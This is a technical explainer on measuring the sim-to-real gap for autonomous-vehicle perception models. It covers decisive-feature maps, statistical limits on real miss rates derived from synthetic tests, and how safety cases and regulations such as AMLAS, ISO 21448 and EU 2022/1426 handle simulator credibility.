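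Whether a model uses the same features in renderings as in photographs matters most for scenes with no real counterpart. A team cannot compare the model's outputs on real and rendered versions of these scenes, so it has to rely on the features being the same.

*A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (2023), an early attempt to measure this, compared maps of the image regions that most influenced a lane-finding network. In the deepest layer examined, the maps for simulated and real images had a similarity of 0.88, which rose to 0.97 after domain adaptation of the simulated images.

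In December 2025, *Quantifying Fidelity* proposed decisive-feature fidelity, a measure that compares only the parts of an image that drive the model's output. Largely the same group examined the measure more strictly in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, published in November 2026.

### How to calculate a decisive map

The method looks for a small change to the image that would change the model's output. The places where it has to alter the pixels form the decisive map. In the November version, the calculation has five steps:

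1. Run the model on the image x and reduce its output to a single number s(x). For a steering model this is the steering value. For a model that marks the drivable area, it is the average probability it assigns to "drivable" over the image.
2. Set a target 0.1 away from that number.
3. Adjust the pixels step by step to bring the output closer to the target, while keeping the changes small and the image smooth.
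4. Among the versions that achieve at least 80 percent of the intended change, keep the one that differs least from the original. If none does, keep the one whose output moved most.
5. Record how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colours.

In the third step, the software minimises this quantity, where x′ is the altered image:

J = (s(x′) − target)² + w × mean|x′ − x| + λ × TV(x′)

The first term is small when the output is close to the target. The second penalises the size of the change, with a weight w that increases during the search. TV, the total variation, adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, so the last term discourages speckled patterns.

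The software does this separately for the real and the synthetic image. It averages each map down to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculates the mean squared difference between the two grids:

DFF = (1/256) × Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here rᵢ and sᵢ are the values in cell i of the real and synthetic maps. Despite the name, a low value means high fidelity.

The distance can be above zero even when the model relies on the same part of both images. For example, in a grid of four cells, if the real map is (0.04, 0, 0, 0) and the synthetic map is (0.08, 0, 0, 0), the place is the same but the change needed is twice as large in the synthetic image, and the distance is 0.0004. If the synthetic map is instead (0, 0.04, 0, 0), the model relies on different places and the distance is 0.0008.

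A distance also gives an engineer little idea of what to repair. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, therefore summarise the map by the kinds of object in the scene. A separate network assigns each cell to one of 19 classes, such as road, sky, building or person. For each class k, the software calculates

cₖ = sum of the map over the cells of class k / number of those cells

If road fills 100 cells whose values add up to 2, its importance is 0.02. The concept-level distance is the mean squared difference between real and synthetic importance over all classes. The individual differences show which classes gain or lose influence in the synthetic image.

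Safaei and colleagues applied this to 2,126 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. On average, terrain, walls and sky influenced the steering model more in the synthetic images than in the real ones, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings influenced it less. An engineer could start by checking how the simulator draws walls and sky. But the labelling network may mislabel synthetic images, which can account for part of such a shift. The researchers also set pass limits from the spread of values in some of the scenes, and they stress that these limits are not safety guarantees.

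### What the November benchmark found

The November study used 96 real images from three KITTI scenes. Ten ControlNet generators each produced a counterpart for every image from a label map, giving 960 pairs. The researchers had trained all ten generators to imitate the renderings in Virtual KITTI 2. One was trained only to do this, while training for the other nine also rewarded agreement with the real image in the tested model's output, its decisive map or its concept values.

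They tested three fixed models. One predicts a steering angle, and the other two are parts of a network called YOLOP that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. Testing each model on all 960 pairs gave 2,880 evaluations.

If similar outputs implied similar evidence, pairs with high output agreement would have a low map distance, and the correlation between the two would be strongly negative. The researchers calculated it on the main scenes and again on 60 images from two scenes that they had kept out of the generators' training:

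| Tested model | Correlation, main scenes | Correlation, held-out scenes | Faithful-looking cases with different evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steering | 0.22 | -0.07 | 163 |
| Drivable area | -0.14 | -0.05 | 116 |
| Lane lines | -0.09 | -0.02 | 147 |

The correlations on the held-out scenes are close to zero, so similar outputs for two images are almost no help in predicting the distance between the model's maps.

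The last column adds up to 426 of the 2,880 evaluations, or 14.8 percent. In these cases the synthetic image ranked high for appearance and output agreement, but the decisive maps or concept values differed strongly. If the two rankings were unrelated, the same rule would still pick out about 13.5 percent of the evaluations, or about 37 fewer cases. The 426 are best understood as a list of images to inspect, since the share depends on where the researchers set the cutoff.

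A high ranking is also relative. With the generator that had learned only to reproduce the renderings, the drivable areas in the real and synthetic images had an average IoU of 0.38. Agreement on lane lines averaged about 0.12 on a scale up to 1, and one of the published examples of high agreement scored 0.20. The researchers judged appearance by similarity to the Virtual KITTI rendering, not to the photograph. Many of these images would fail an ordinary paired test, without any need to look at a map.

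One generator, trained to match the steering model's decisive maps, had the best agreement on the drivable area, with an average IoU of 0.58. But its images were visibly broken and had the highest average pixel error of the ten, measured against their targets. A team that selected its simulator by IoU alone would have chosen this generator.

### No clear gain from tuning the generator

*Quantifying Fidelity* reported that tuning a generator by its decisive maps reduced the map distance for all three models, by between 0.008 and 0.064. The November study did not replicate this result. None of the nine guided generators had a significantly lower map distance than the one trained only to reproduce the renderings.

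In the first study, a small network adjusted settings such as contrast, blur and the strength of ControlNet's guidance. In the second, the researchers retrained ControlNet itself, used a different version of the map calculation, and evaluated on a smaller set of pairs with stricter requirements for matching image sizes. They say they cannot tell which of these changes accounts for the different result.

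With 96 pairs, the study could have missed a small benefit. All three generators tuned for the steering model also produced visibly damaged images, so the training itself seems to have gone wrong for that model. Such tuning could still help, but there is no good reason yet to assume that it makes a simulator's tests more valid.

### How reliable the maps are

A correlation near zero can mean that outputs and evidence are independent, but it would also appear if the maps were mostly noise. The benchmark's apparent findings about differing evidence all depend on ruling out noise.

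The strongest evidence that the method measures more than noise comes from a test with a known answer. The researchers trained two extra copies of the steering model on images with a small patch added near one corner. For the first copy, the patch was the only clue to the correct steering value. For the second, the patch was useless, so the model had to use the road. On 60 new images, the researchers set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model. The first copy's maps put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the second copy. The first copy's maps were also about twice as far from the original model's maps as the second copy's were. The method can therefore detect a model that gives the right output for the wrong reason, at least when the wrong reason is as obvious as a planted patch. The researchers could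 not build a comparable test for drivable areas or lane lines.

They also repeated the search from slightly different starting points on six images and got similar maps each time. This shows that the method is repeatable, but not that its maps are correct.

The researchers also computed the distances with a second explanation method, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. The distances from the two methods correlated strongly for the drivable area (0.87) but weakly for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). For the steering and lane-line models, then, the pairs that look worst depend on the method chosen. The researchers conclude that the measure is suitable for screening a large set of images but not for ranking individual generators.

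Agreement is good for the drivable-area model, but its distance mostly reflects how large the changes were, not where they occurred, as in the second of the four-cell examples. So none of the three models has a distance that both methods confirm and that mainly reflects location.

The findings about walls and sky are also less certain because many of the steering maps in the study by Safaei and colleagues show a change that missed its target. In a check of 50 searches, the median search for the steering model ended 0.40 away from its target, while the tolerance was 0.08. The searches for the other two models typically came within 0.01.

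### Applying the method to pedestrians

None of the three models detects pedestrians, so the benchmark provides no evidence about whether a pedestrian detector relies on the same features in real and rendered people. The method would need changes before it could be used to test this.

The first change is that a team could set s to the detector's confidence in the box around one person. An average over the whole image suits a large area such as the road, but one distant person would hardly affect it. The map would then show whether the detector's confidence depends on the person's legs, the outline of a coat or the stripes of the crossing underneath.

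The grid would also have to be finer. On KITTI images, each cell of the 16 by 16 grid covers about 78 by 24 pixels, so a distant pedestrian can be smaller than one cell and may disappear from the class labels. The November study advises caution about small classes, including people.

A team would then need a test like the one with the planted patch. For example, it could train a copy of its detector to depend on sharp outlines and check whether the maps show that dependence. Without such a test, a low distance for pedestrians would be hard to interpret.

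A low distance would not show that the evidence is sound, either. A detector that recognises people mainly by the crossing they stand on may do so in both the real and rendered versions. The rendered test would then be faithful, but the detector would still miss people who cross elsewhere.

The November study recommends treating a large distance as a reason to distrust a synthetic result or to send the scene for manual review, but not treating a small distance as certification, because it removes only one concern. The computation takes only about one second per map and 50 minutes for the whole benchmark on one graphics processor.

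A team would also have to repeat the comparison for the version of the detector that runs in the car. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* pointed out that models may behave differently after they are converted and optimised for a vehicle's limited hardware. Maps from the development version may therefore not apply to the version in the car.

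## What synthetic tests can say about a real miss rate

A team that wants to claim a real miss rate below one in a thousand usually has a very large synthetic test and a much smaller set of matched real and synthetic images. Together, the two datasets give an upper limit on the real miss rate, and the number of matched pairs largely determines how low that limit can be.

### An upper limit from matched scenes

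When the detector misses a real pedestrian in a matched scene, it either misses the synthetic counterpart too or finds it (false confidence). So

real miss rate = rate of misses in both versions + rate of false confidence

where both rates are shares of all pairs. Misses in both versions can't be more common than synthetic misses overall, which gives the limit:

real miss rate ≤ synthetic miss rate + rate of false confidence

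In the invented example of 200 matched pedestrians, the synthetic miss rate was 10 percent and the rate of false confidence was 7.5 percent. Their sum, 17.5 percent, is the upper limit on the real miss rate, which was 10 percent. The limit exceeds the real miss rate by the rate of false alarms, so a simulator that produces many false alarms gives a valid but loose limit.

In practice, the team has to estimate these rates from samples. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without an event, 3/n is an upper limit at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to invented tests in which the detector finds every synthetic person and the pairs show no false confidence:

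| Synthetic trials | Matched pairs | Upper limit on the real miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.00003 + 0.001 = 0.00103 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.000003 + 0.001 = 0.001003 |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 0.00003 + 0.0005 = 0.00053 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 0.00003 + 0.0333 = about 0.033 |

Each of the two limits has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so their sum holds with at least 90 percent confidence. Rendering ten times as many images lowers the sum by less than 3 percent, while doubling the number of pairs almost halves it. With 90 pairs, the number Cheng and colleagues used, the real miss rate could still be as high as about 3.3 percent even after a perfect result. A single case of false confidence in 3,000 pairs would raise the limit based on the pairs from 0.001 to about 0.0016.

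The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of scenes that the car will meet. Thirty consecutive frames of one pedestrian are closer to one trial than to thirty.

When neither test finds a failure, the synthetic one adds nothing. If the detector found every synthetic person in the 3,000 pairs with no false confidence, it also found every real person. The 3,000 real images alone then give an upper limit of 0.001 on the real miss rate at 95 percent confidence, slightly better than the combined result.

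The synthetic test becomes useful when the detector does miss people. Suppose it misses 150 people in the 3,000 pairs, the same ones in both versions, and 5,000 of the 100,000 in the large synthetic test. At 90 percent confidence, the real images alone give an upper limit of about 5.5 percent on the real miss rate, and adding the synthetic results lowers it to about 5.2 percent.

Published studies often include far fewer real-world tests than simulated ones. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* covers 10,782 simulated scenarios but only a limited set of runs with a physical vehicle. The earlier *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) repeated simulated tests on a track. In tests that simulation had rated safe or marginally safe, the car stayed safe in 93.3 percent of the track runs, which is consistent with one violation in 15 runs. Even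 if the runs were independent, the true violation rate could be as high as 28 percent. In one of these tests, the car's minimum distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in its first track run.

More simulated runs cannot make up for this, because they reduce only the sampling error of the simulated test. They do not reduce what *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) calls the bias of the simulator.

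### Using synthetic results to correct a real estimate

Paired results can still reduce the number of real tests a team needs. Suppose a detector misses 8 percent of 100 real pedestrians, 6 percent of their synthetic counterparts, and 5 percent of pedestrians in 10,000 more synthetic scenes. This suggests that the 100 paired scenes were a little harder than average, so the 8 percent estimate of the real miss rate is probably a little too high.

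The method of control variates makes this correction. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to tests of vehicles and robots with this formula:

μ̂ = (1/n) × Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) × Σ βG′ⱼ

Here Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the real and synthetic results in pair i, and G′ⱼ is the result of additional synthetic test j. There are n pairs and k additional tests, and β sets the strength of the correction. With β = 0.5, the example gives 8 − 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 percent.

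A constant error in the simulator cancels out here too, because it enters both synthetic averages. But the pairs and the additional scenes must come from the same mix. If the additional scenes are easier, the formula corrects for the difference as if the pairs had been harder by chance.

The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between real and synthetic results. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

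Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

When synthetic tests are plentiful, k/(k + n) is close to 1, and the variance shrinks to 1 − ρ² times its value without simulation. Each real test is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones:

| Correlation | Remaining variance | Value of one real test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.17 | 97% | 1.03 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 1.19 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.96 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10.3 |

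The values 0.4 and 0.7 are close to the correlations that Rosenzweig and colleagues found on regenerated Cityscapes images, for all classes together and for people. Those are correlations between overlap scores, and the correlation between individual misses could be quite different. In the example of 200 pedestrians it is only 0.17, even though the real and synthetic miss rates are identical. A simulator with the right average miss rate therefore saves almost no real tests unless the detector also tends to miss the same people in the real and synthetic versions.

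### Savings in driving and robot experiments

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. They had 138 pairs and 781 additional simulations for intersections, and 75 pairs and 423 additional simulations for winding roads. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle and the average deviation from the centre of the lane. The correlations were above 0.9, and the variance fell by 70 to 83 percent. For distance at intersections, matching the precision of the 138 pairs without simulation would have required 807 real samples.

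These savings probably don't carry over to pedestrian detection. A simulation based on a recording of a real drive is likely to reproduce the distances to other cars well, but whether a detector misses a pedestrian can depend on a few blurred pixels.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation between simulated and real results over 200 pairs was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3 percent. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs with that correlation are as informative as 200 real tests alone. Including the 50 training pairs, the method needs 195 pairs, or about five fewer real tests. The function is more useful when a team can train it on data from elsewhere,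 as Luo and colleagues did in a comparison of two kinds of driving simulation.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to test how well a robot arm picks up and places objects such as toy kitchen items. The study fixed β at 1 and calculated intervals that are valid even for small samples. For one control program, the correlation was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 additional simulations, the average interval width shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which saved about a quarter of the real trials. Under the variance formula, the saving would be nearly half, so the stricter guarantee and the fixed β probably reduced the gain.

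A second program had a correlation of 0.59, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20 percent. The researchers increased the number of simulations to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the interval had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000. The remaining width came from the differences between real and simulated results in the 60 pairs. When the researchers left out a difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

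Badithela and colleagues also warn that intervals from control variates can be too narrow when a team has few pairs, because the team has to estimate the variance from those pairs and may underestimate it. In their experiments, such intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, and adding simulations could make this worse.

This problem is more serious for a good pedestrian detector. If it misses three people in the real images of 3,000 pairs, the estimated correlation depends almost entirely on whether it also misses those three in the synthetic images. If it misses nobody, the team can't calculate a correlation and has to rely on the rule of three again. Control variates therefore help more when the miss rate is several percent than when the team wants to show that it is below one in a thousand.

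### Testing for equivalence

A team may instead want to show that its simulator is close enough to reality. An ordinary significance test that finds no significant difference between the real and synthetic miss rates does not show that the simulator is valid.

Suppose a detector misses 5 of 50 real pedestrians and 2 of 50 rendered ones. The difference of 6 percentage points is not statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +16 points. The real miss rate could be 16 points higher than the synthetic one, and the sample is too small to show it. Accepting a simulator because the difference is not significant would reward teams for collecting less real data.

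An equivalence test requires positive evidence of similarity. The team first sets the largest difference it will accept, say 2 percentage points, and accepts the simulator only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The simulator clearly fails in the test with 50 people. With 100,000 people in each test and miss rates of 5.3 and 5.0 percent, the difference is statistically significant, but the simulator passes because the interval runs only from about 0.1 to 0.5 points.

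*Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios* (Wu, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents an equivalence test developed at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars. The data contain no images, only descriptions of how two cars move in the seconds before a rear-end collision. Researchers use such data to estimate how many injuries an emergency braking system would prevent. The test compares four properties, including injury risk and how hard each car brakes.

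For each property, it divides the reference crashes into five groups of equal size, from low to high values, and calculates what share of the synthetic crashes falls within the same boundaries. Each group receives a weight w, which is higher if many injuries would remain even with emergency braking. If r and s are a group's shares in the reference and synthetic data, the two measures of difference are:

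θ = largest value of w × |s − r| / r in any group

Θ = sum of w × |s − r| over all groups

A property passes only if the 95 percent range of plausible values lies within the margin for both measures, which is 0.10 for θ and 0.05 for Θ. A group with 20 percent of the reference crashes, 26 percent of the synthetic ones and a weight of 0.8 has a weighted deviation (θ) of 0.24, so the property would fail.

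The table shows the ranges for injury risk and how many of the four properties passed:

| Dataset | θ for injury risk | Θ for injury risk | Properties passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reconstructed German crashes | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 1 |
| The same crashes, reweighted | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 4 |
| Crashes simulated with a driver model | 0.26 to 0.41 | 0.05 to 0.09 | 0 |

The German data include only crashes with injuries, so serious crashes are overrepresented. Wu and colleagues corrected this by weighting the crashes to match the injury risk in the reference data. This weighting largely guarantees the pass on injury risk, so the other three properties are better evidence. The researchers caution that the driver model may have failed because they ran too few simulations. The 200 reference crashes are also a sample from a statistical model of American crashes, so passing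 means equivalence to that model rather than directly to recorded crashes.

The margin in any such test must be small enough for the claim it supports. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, 17 of 500 road tests end in a near miss, a rate of 3.4 percent, and the margin is 2 points. The first simulator fails the test, even with twice as many runs. An improved version passes, and 50,000 further simulations then put the simulated rate between 2.7 and 3.0 percent. That narrow range applies only to the simulator. With the 2-point margin added, the real rate could be as high as about 5 percent, roughly the same upper limit as the 500 road tests give alone.

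A margin of 2 percentage points would be useless for a claimed miss rate of one in a thousand. Zhao and colleagues also warn that when failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that omits the same hazards will appear to agree with it. Any similarity threshold in a safety case therefore needs to be justified for the claim it supports. The margin can also be one-sided, to guard mainly against a simulator that understates the miss rate.

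### Rare scenes without real counterparts

All these calculations are valid only if the pairs are representative of the scenes in the claim. They are not representative if the claim includes rare or dangerous scenes that nobody has recorded.

Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrians in the ODD is a child who runs out between parked cars at night. A random sample of 3,000 pairs would include about three such children. Even if the detector found all three in both versions, the 95 percent limit on false confidence for this group would be 63 percent. If the sample has no such pairs, the data give no limit for the group. Assuming a false confidence rate of 100 percent for these children raises the overall limit only from about 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent, so an overall miss rate can look acceptable while the team knows almost nothing about how often the detector misses them.

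Reweighting can correct the mix of scenes, but only if each important kind appears in the pairs. Luo and colleagues suggest adapting their method this way because developers often collect more of the interesting or critical scenes.

Choosing the wrong scenes can mislead a team even when the simulator is perfect. Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, tested this at Bosch on eight mathematical benchmark problems with a true failure rate of 1 percent. They calculated 95 percent upper limits on that rate from simulation alone. When the simulation model was exact but its inputs came from a different mix than the real ones, 67.5 percent of the limits were too low.

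Their own method assumes the worst results consistent with the measured differences between simulation and reality. In this test, none of its upper limits was too low, but their averages ranged from 13 to 93 percent across the problems, far above the true rate of 1 percent. The guarantee also requires validation data that cover the inputs the real system will receive, and such data are missing for rare scenes.

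A team can at least check whether false confidence becomes more common as recorded scenes become more like the missing ones, for example from daylight to dusk to a lit street at night. A rising rate would be a clear warning. A steady rate would be somewhat reassuring, but a detector could still fail completely beyond the last recorded condition, as one did in the darkest of the images that Pais and colleagues artificially darkened.

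Staged tests with a child-sized dummy can supply some of the missing pairs, but this assumes that the detector reacts to the dummy as it would to a child. Zhao and colleagues propose combining test results with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its makers developed it, but they leave the mathematics of that argument to future work. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly conclude that methods like Sim2Val make imperfect simulators useful under explicit assumptions but do not provide a general confidence score. For the child between parked cars, the team must assume that false confidence is no more common there than in the scenes someone could record.

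## How safety cases and regulators deal with the reality gap

A safety case should identify where it relies on simulated results also holding for scenes nobody has recorded, and which claims depend on that assumption.

The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues deals with the reality gap at three stages. When developers validate their data, they have to consider the gap between their samples and the real environment. An explanatory note to this requirement advises them to identify the gaps in a simulation and demonstrate that they are not material. For verification, the argument pattern includes a goal that the test environment sufficiently represents the platform the system will run on, but the guidance does not develop this goal. Developers who test the complete system in simulation have to demonstrate sufficient confidence that the simulator represents the actual operating environment.

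Hawkins and colleagues add that a simulator may need its own approval process, similar to the qualification of software tools in aviation. They also recommend recording its configuration so that a team can regenerate the same data and check the simulator systematically.

### When a gap is material

The guidance does not define "material". One reasonable reading is that a difference is material if correcting it could change whether the system meets a safety requirement. Suppose the requirement allows a miss rate of 7 percent, and a detector misses 4 percent of the people in a rendered test. When the team adds the coloured fringes of a real lens, the rate rises to 4.2 percent, so the missing fringes were not material, at least on their own. When the team adds sensor noise instead, the rate rises to 9 percent, which breaches the requirement, so the missing noise was material.

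A team can test many differences this way, but only those it knows about and can simulate. Two effects that are harmless separately may also cause misses when combined. A paired test includes the unknown differences but requires recorded scenes. A thorough argument would therefore use both methods.

Whether a gap matters also depends on the rest of the car. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector that has to reach 80 percent accuracy but doesn't do so in every image. The system compensates by taking the majority result from several consecutive images. With five images, 80 percent accuracy per image and independent errors, the majority is wrong in 5.8 percent of cases. If the cause of an error, such as poor contrast, persists through all five images, that rises to 20 percent. A simulator that adds new random noise to every image could therefore match the real accuracy per image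 and still understate the system's error rate by more than a factor of three.

### Six ways to handle the transfer goal

In the rendered-night example, the transfer goal was that results from the rendered scenes hold on real streets. A safety case can address this goal in six ways. The table describes them using the GSN elements introduced earlier and one more, the justification, which explains why a choice in the argument is appropriate.

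| Approach | GSN elements |
|---|---|
| Confine the claim to the simulator | Context: the system operates in the simulator. The argument needs no transfer goal. |
| Assume similarity | Assumption: the detector responds to rendered people as it does to real ones. |
| Argue that rendering is good enough | Goal: the rendered images are realistic enough for this test. Solution: a study of the renderer |
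| Show similarity against a threshold | Goal: real and synthetic results differ by no more than a stated limit. Solution: the comparison. Justification: why the limit is strict enough |
| Use a validated generator | Goal: results transfer between photographs and generated images. Solution: a paired test. Assumption: label maps from the simulator resemble those from real streets. |
| Leave the question open | The transfer goal with a hollow diamond and no solution |

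Confining the claim, as SMIRK does, is logically sound, but a reviewer should check that the limit is restated whenever someone else uses the result. If the safety case for a whole car cites the goal "the detector meets its safety requirements" without its context, the claim appears to cover real people, although there is no new evidence about them.

An assumption can be acceptable if it refers to a supporting argument elsewhere. For example, AMLAS assumes that a project has correctly defined the safety requirements for its machine-learning component, and expects the safety case for the overall system to supply the argument and evidence. A reviewer can therefore ask what supports an assumption of similarity. If nothing does, every claim that rests on the assumption is conditional. KI Absicherung's argument can also contain this assumption without stating it, which makes review harder because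 the diagram has no element to question.

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor key assumptions while the system operates. For example, a car can measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. But no sensor in the car can detect that the simulator drew dark coats badly. The manufacturer would have to compare recordings from the road with simulated versions of them to check, after release, whether the simulation is similar enough to reality.

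If an author argues, as Hagn does, that rendering is now good enough, a reviewer should ask for which detector and which safety claim. The evidence should come from testing a detector trained on real images, since better results from training on synthetic data don't show that the rendering is good enough to support the claim. More generally, Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that reducing a discrepancy between simulation and reality, or adding real-world content to a simulation, doesn't by itself show that simulated and physical tests produce the same verdict.

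The generator approach needs closer examination because it uses real data twice. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish real-world information used to build a method from real-world evidence used to test it. Rosenzweig and colleagues took both from Cityscapes, training the generator on one part of the dataset and using photographs from another part for the paired test. A reviewer could ask for pairs from other cities and cameras, and for evidence that the new scenes contain nothing the generator renders poorly.

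Leaving the goal undeveloped is better than making an unsupported assumption because the diagram shows that work remains. A reviewer can then ask who will supply the evidence, from what data, and which higher claims depend on it. The argument is still incomplete, though, so it cannot justify putting the car on the road. AMLAS can leave its goal about the test environment open because general guidance cannot supply evidence for a particular project, but a finished safety case has to supply that evidence.

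### A threshold argument for a driverless train

A threshold gives the reviewer numbers to check. The most explicit example comes from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), which applies its method to a driverless regional train from the German research project safe.trAIn. The paper examines the train's track detector, a network that classifies each pixel of a camera image as track or not track.

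The method begins with a list of AI safety concerns, as in KI Absicherung, but this list has a separate entry for problems with synthetic data. Developers break each concern down into goals and derive a verifiable requirement from each goal, which means one that a project either meets or does not. For synthetic data there are two such requirements:

|P(real) − P(synthetic)| ≤ ε₁

Δ(A(real), A(synthetic)) ≤ ε₂

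P is the detector's average performance on a dataset, measured here by mIoU. A is the distribution of neuron activations in selected layers when the network processes the dataset, and Δ measures how far apart two such distributions are. The developers set the thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ in advance.

Schnitzer and colleagues include the activations because performance figures depend heavily on the datasets used, so similar averages are not enough. Comparing activations is meant to check that the network does not process synthetic and real images in systematically different ways. If the distance between the activations exceeds ε₂, the synthetic data are questionable.

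The researchers leave a GSN version of their method to future work. For the reality gap, it could look like this:

| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The reality gap does not make the track detector unsafe. |
| Performance goal | Average performance on real and synthetic images is sufficiently similar. |
| Solution for the performance goal | Measured difference in mIoU, compared with ε₁ |
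| Perception goal | The network processes real and synthetic images in a sufficiently similar way. |
| Solution for the perception goal | Measured distance between activations, compared with ε₂ |
| Justification | Record of why the experts chose ε₁ and ε₂ |

This is clearly better than just claiming that the data are representative. But the case study is only an illustration, without threshold values. Schnitzer and colleagues say that no threshold suits every case and leave the choice to a team of AI, safety and railway experts.

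The choice is difficult because the mIoU is not a failure rate. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that safe.trAIn considers a 1 percent probability of failure on demand an appropriate safety objective. A drop of one percentage point in mIoU could come from slightly inaccurate edges in every image, which may be harmless, or from missing the whole track in one image out of 100, which would use up the entire 1 percent. The experts need to know which errors caused the drop before they can decide whether it is acceptable.

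### Equal averages without a shared failure

A small example shows what the two requirements can miss. A team has 100 real scenes with one pedestrian in each, and a synthetic twin of every scene. The detector misses the pedestrian in real scenes 1 to 5 and in synthetic scenes 6 to 10, and finds all the others.

If performance is measured by miss rate, the result is 5 percent on both datasets, and a difference of zero passes any threshold. Yet the synthetic test reproduced none of the five real failures, and the five failures it did produce did not occur in the real data.

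The requirement on activations can also fail to reveal this, because it compares whole datasets. Suppose one neuron is active only when the detector misses someone. It is active in 5 of the 100 real images and 5 of the 100 synthetic ones, so its two distributions are identical. But in each of the ten affected pairs, it is active in one image and inactive in the other. Comparing activations pair by pair, as in Cheng and colleagues' latent-feature fidelity, would reveal the difference.

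Schnitzer and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They require the datasets in such a comparison to be similar in other respects, for example in the share of images with certain weather or objects on the track, and to be large enough for statistically significant results. These requirements rule out many misleading comparisons, but they do not help here, because the datasets already match scene by scene and the averages discard that information.

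Expert judgement is a better safeguard than thresholds. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that definitive thresholds for one component can lead to wrong conclusions and a false sense of confidence. They want safety, AI and railway experts to assess the evidence together and document whether it is adequate. Experts who looked at the failed images would soon notice that the images came from different scenes. Schnitzer and colleagues also do not claim that their metrics are sufficient to show the absence of the problem. The example is therefore an objection to treating two passed thresholds as proof, which the researchers do not do.

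A project could add a third requirement to limit the rate of false confidence in matched scenes. In the example, this rate is 5 percent, but could be as high as about 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. A project that allows only 1 percent would reject the simulator, or at least not rely on it to rule out failures.

Schnitzer and colleagues justify using synthetic data partly by the lack of real data on events such as railway accidents. The team cannot measure performance on real images of these events, so the argument needs a separate goal for extending the result from recorded to unrecorded scenes.

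This comparison is only part of the safe.trAIn argument. Thomas and Conrad list five pillars: testing with real and simulated data, processes adapted to perception, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, and monitoring during operation. They consider the safety levels achievable with a single machine-learning component too low for most safety-critical uses, so other components, or checks against independent information such as maps, have to compensate for its errors. This can make the argument less dependent on the transfer goal, but a reviewer should ask whether the evidence for the other components comes from the same simulator.

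### What the ISO standards leave to the developer

For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera and its software work as designed but do not detect a pedestrian against a low sun. It requires developers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI. Thomas and Conrad say it covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors.

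The acceptance criteria apply to a vehicle on the road, so a result from synthetic data can help to meet them only if the developer can argue that it transfers. Neither document sets a general numerical limit for the reality gap, so the developer has to derive one from the criteria for its own system. For example, if the criteria allow a miss rate of 1 percent and the upper limit on the synthetic miss rate is 0.4 percent, the rate of false confidence may be at most 0.6 percent.

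### Credibility assessment in the European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles, sets out how to assess the credibility of virtual tests. The assessment applies to the whole toolchain, the combination of simulation tools that a manufacturer uses to validate its system. It covers what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces reality, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the operational design domain (ODD). The assessment results in an envelope, the limits within which the toolchain may support the approval.

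For the rendered night, a manufacturer would have to do roughly the following:

1. State the purpose of the test and the simulator's assumptions and limitations, and justify why the tolerated difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for that purpose.
2. Check the software for errors and vary the simulator's parameters to find out which of them affect the results most.
3. Compare simulated with real results in a set of validation scenarios. The regulation gives the detection rate as one possible metric.
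4. Estimate the uncertainty in the input data, the parameters and the structure of the models, calculate its effect on the test results, and add safety margins where necessary.
5. Document all this in a "simulation handbook" and keep it up to date for as long as the simulation is in use.

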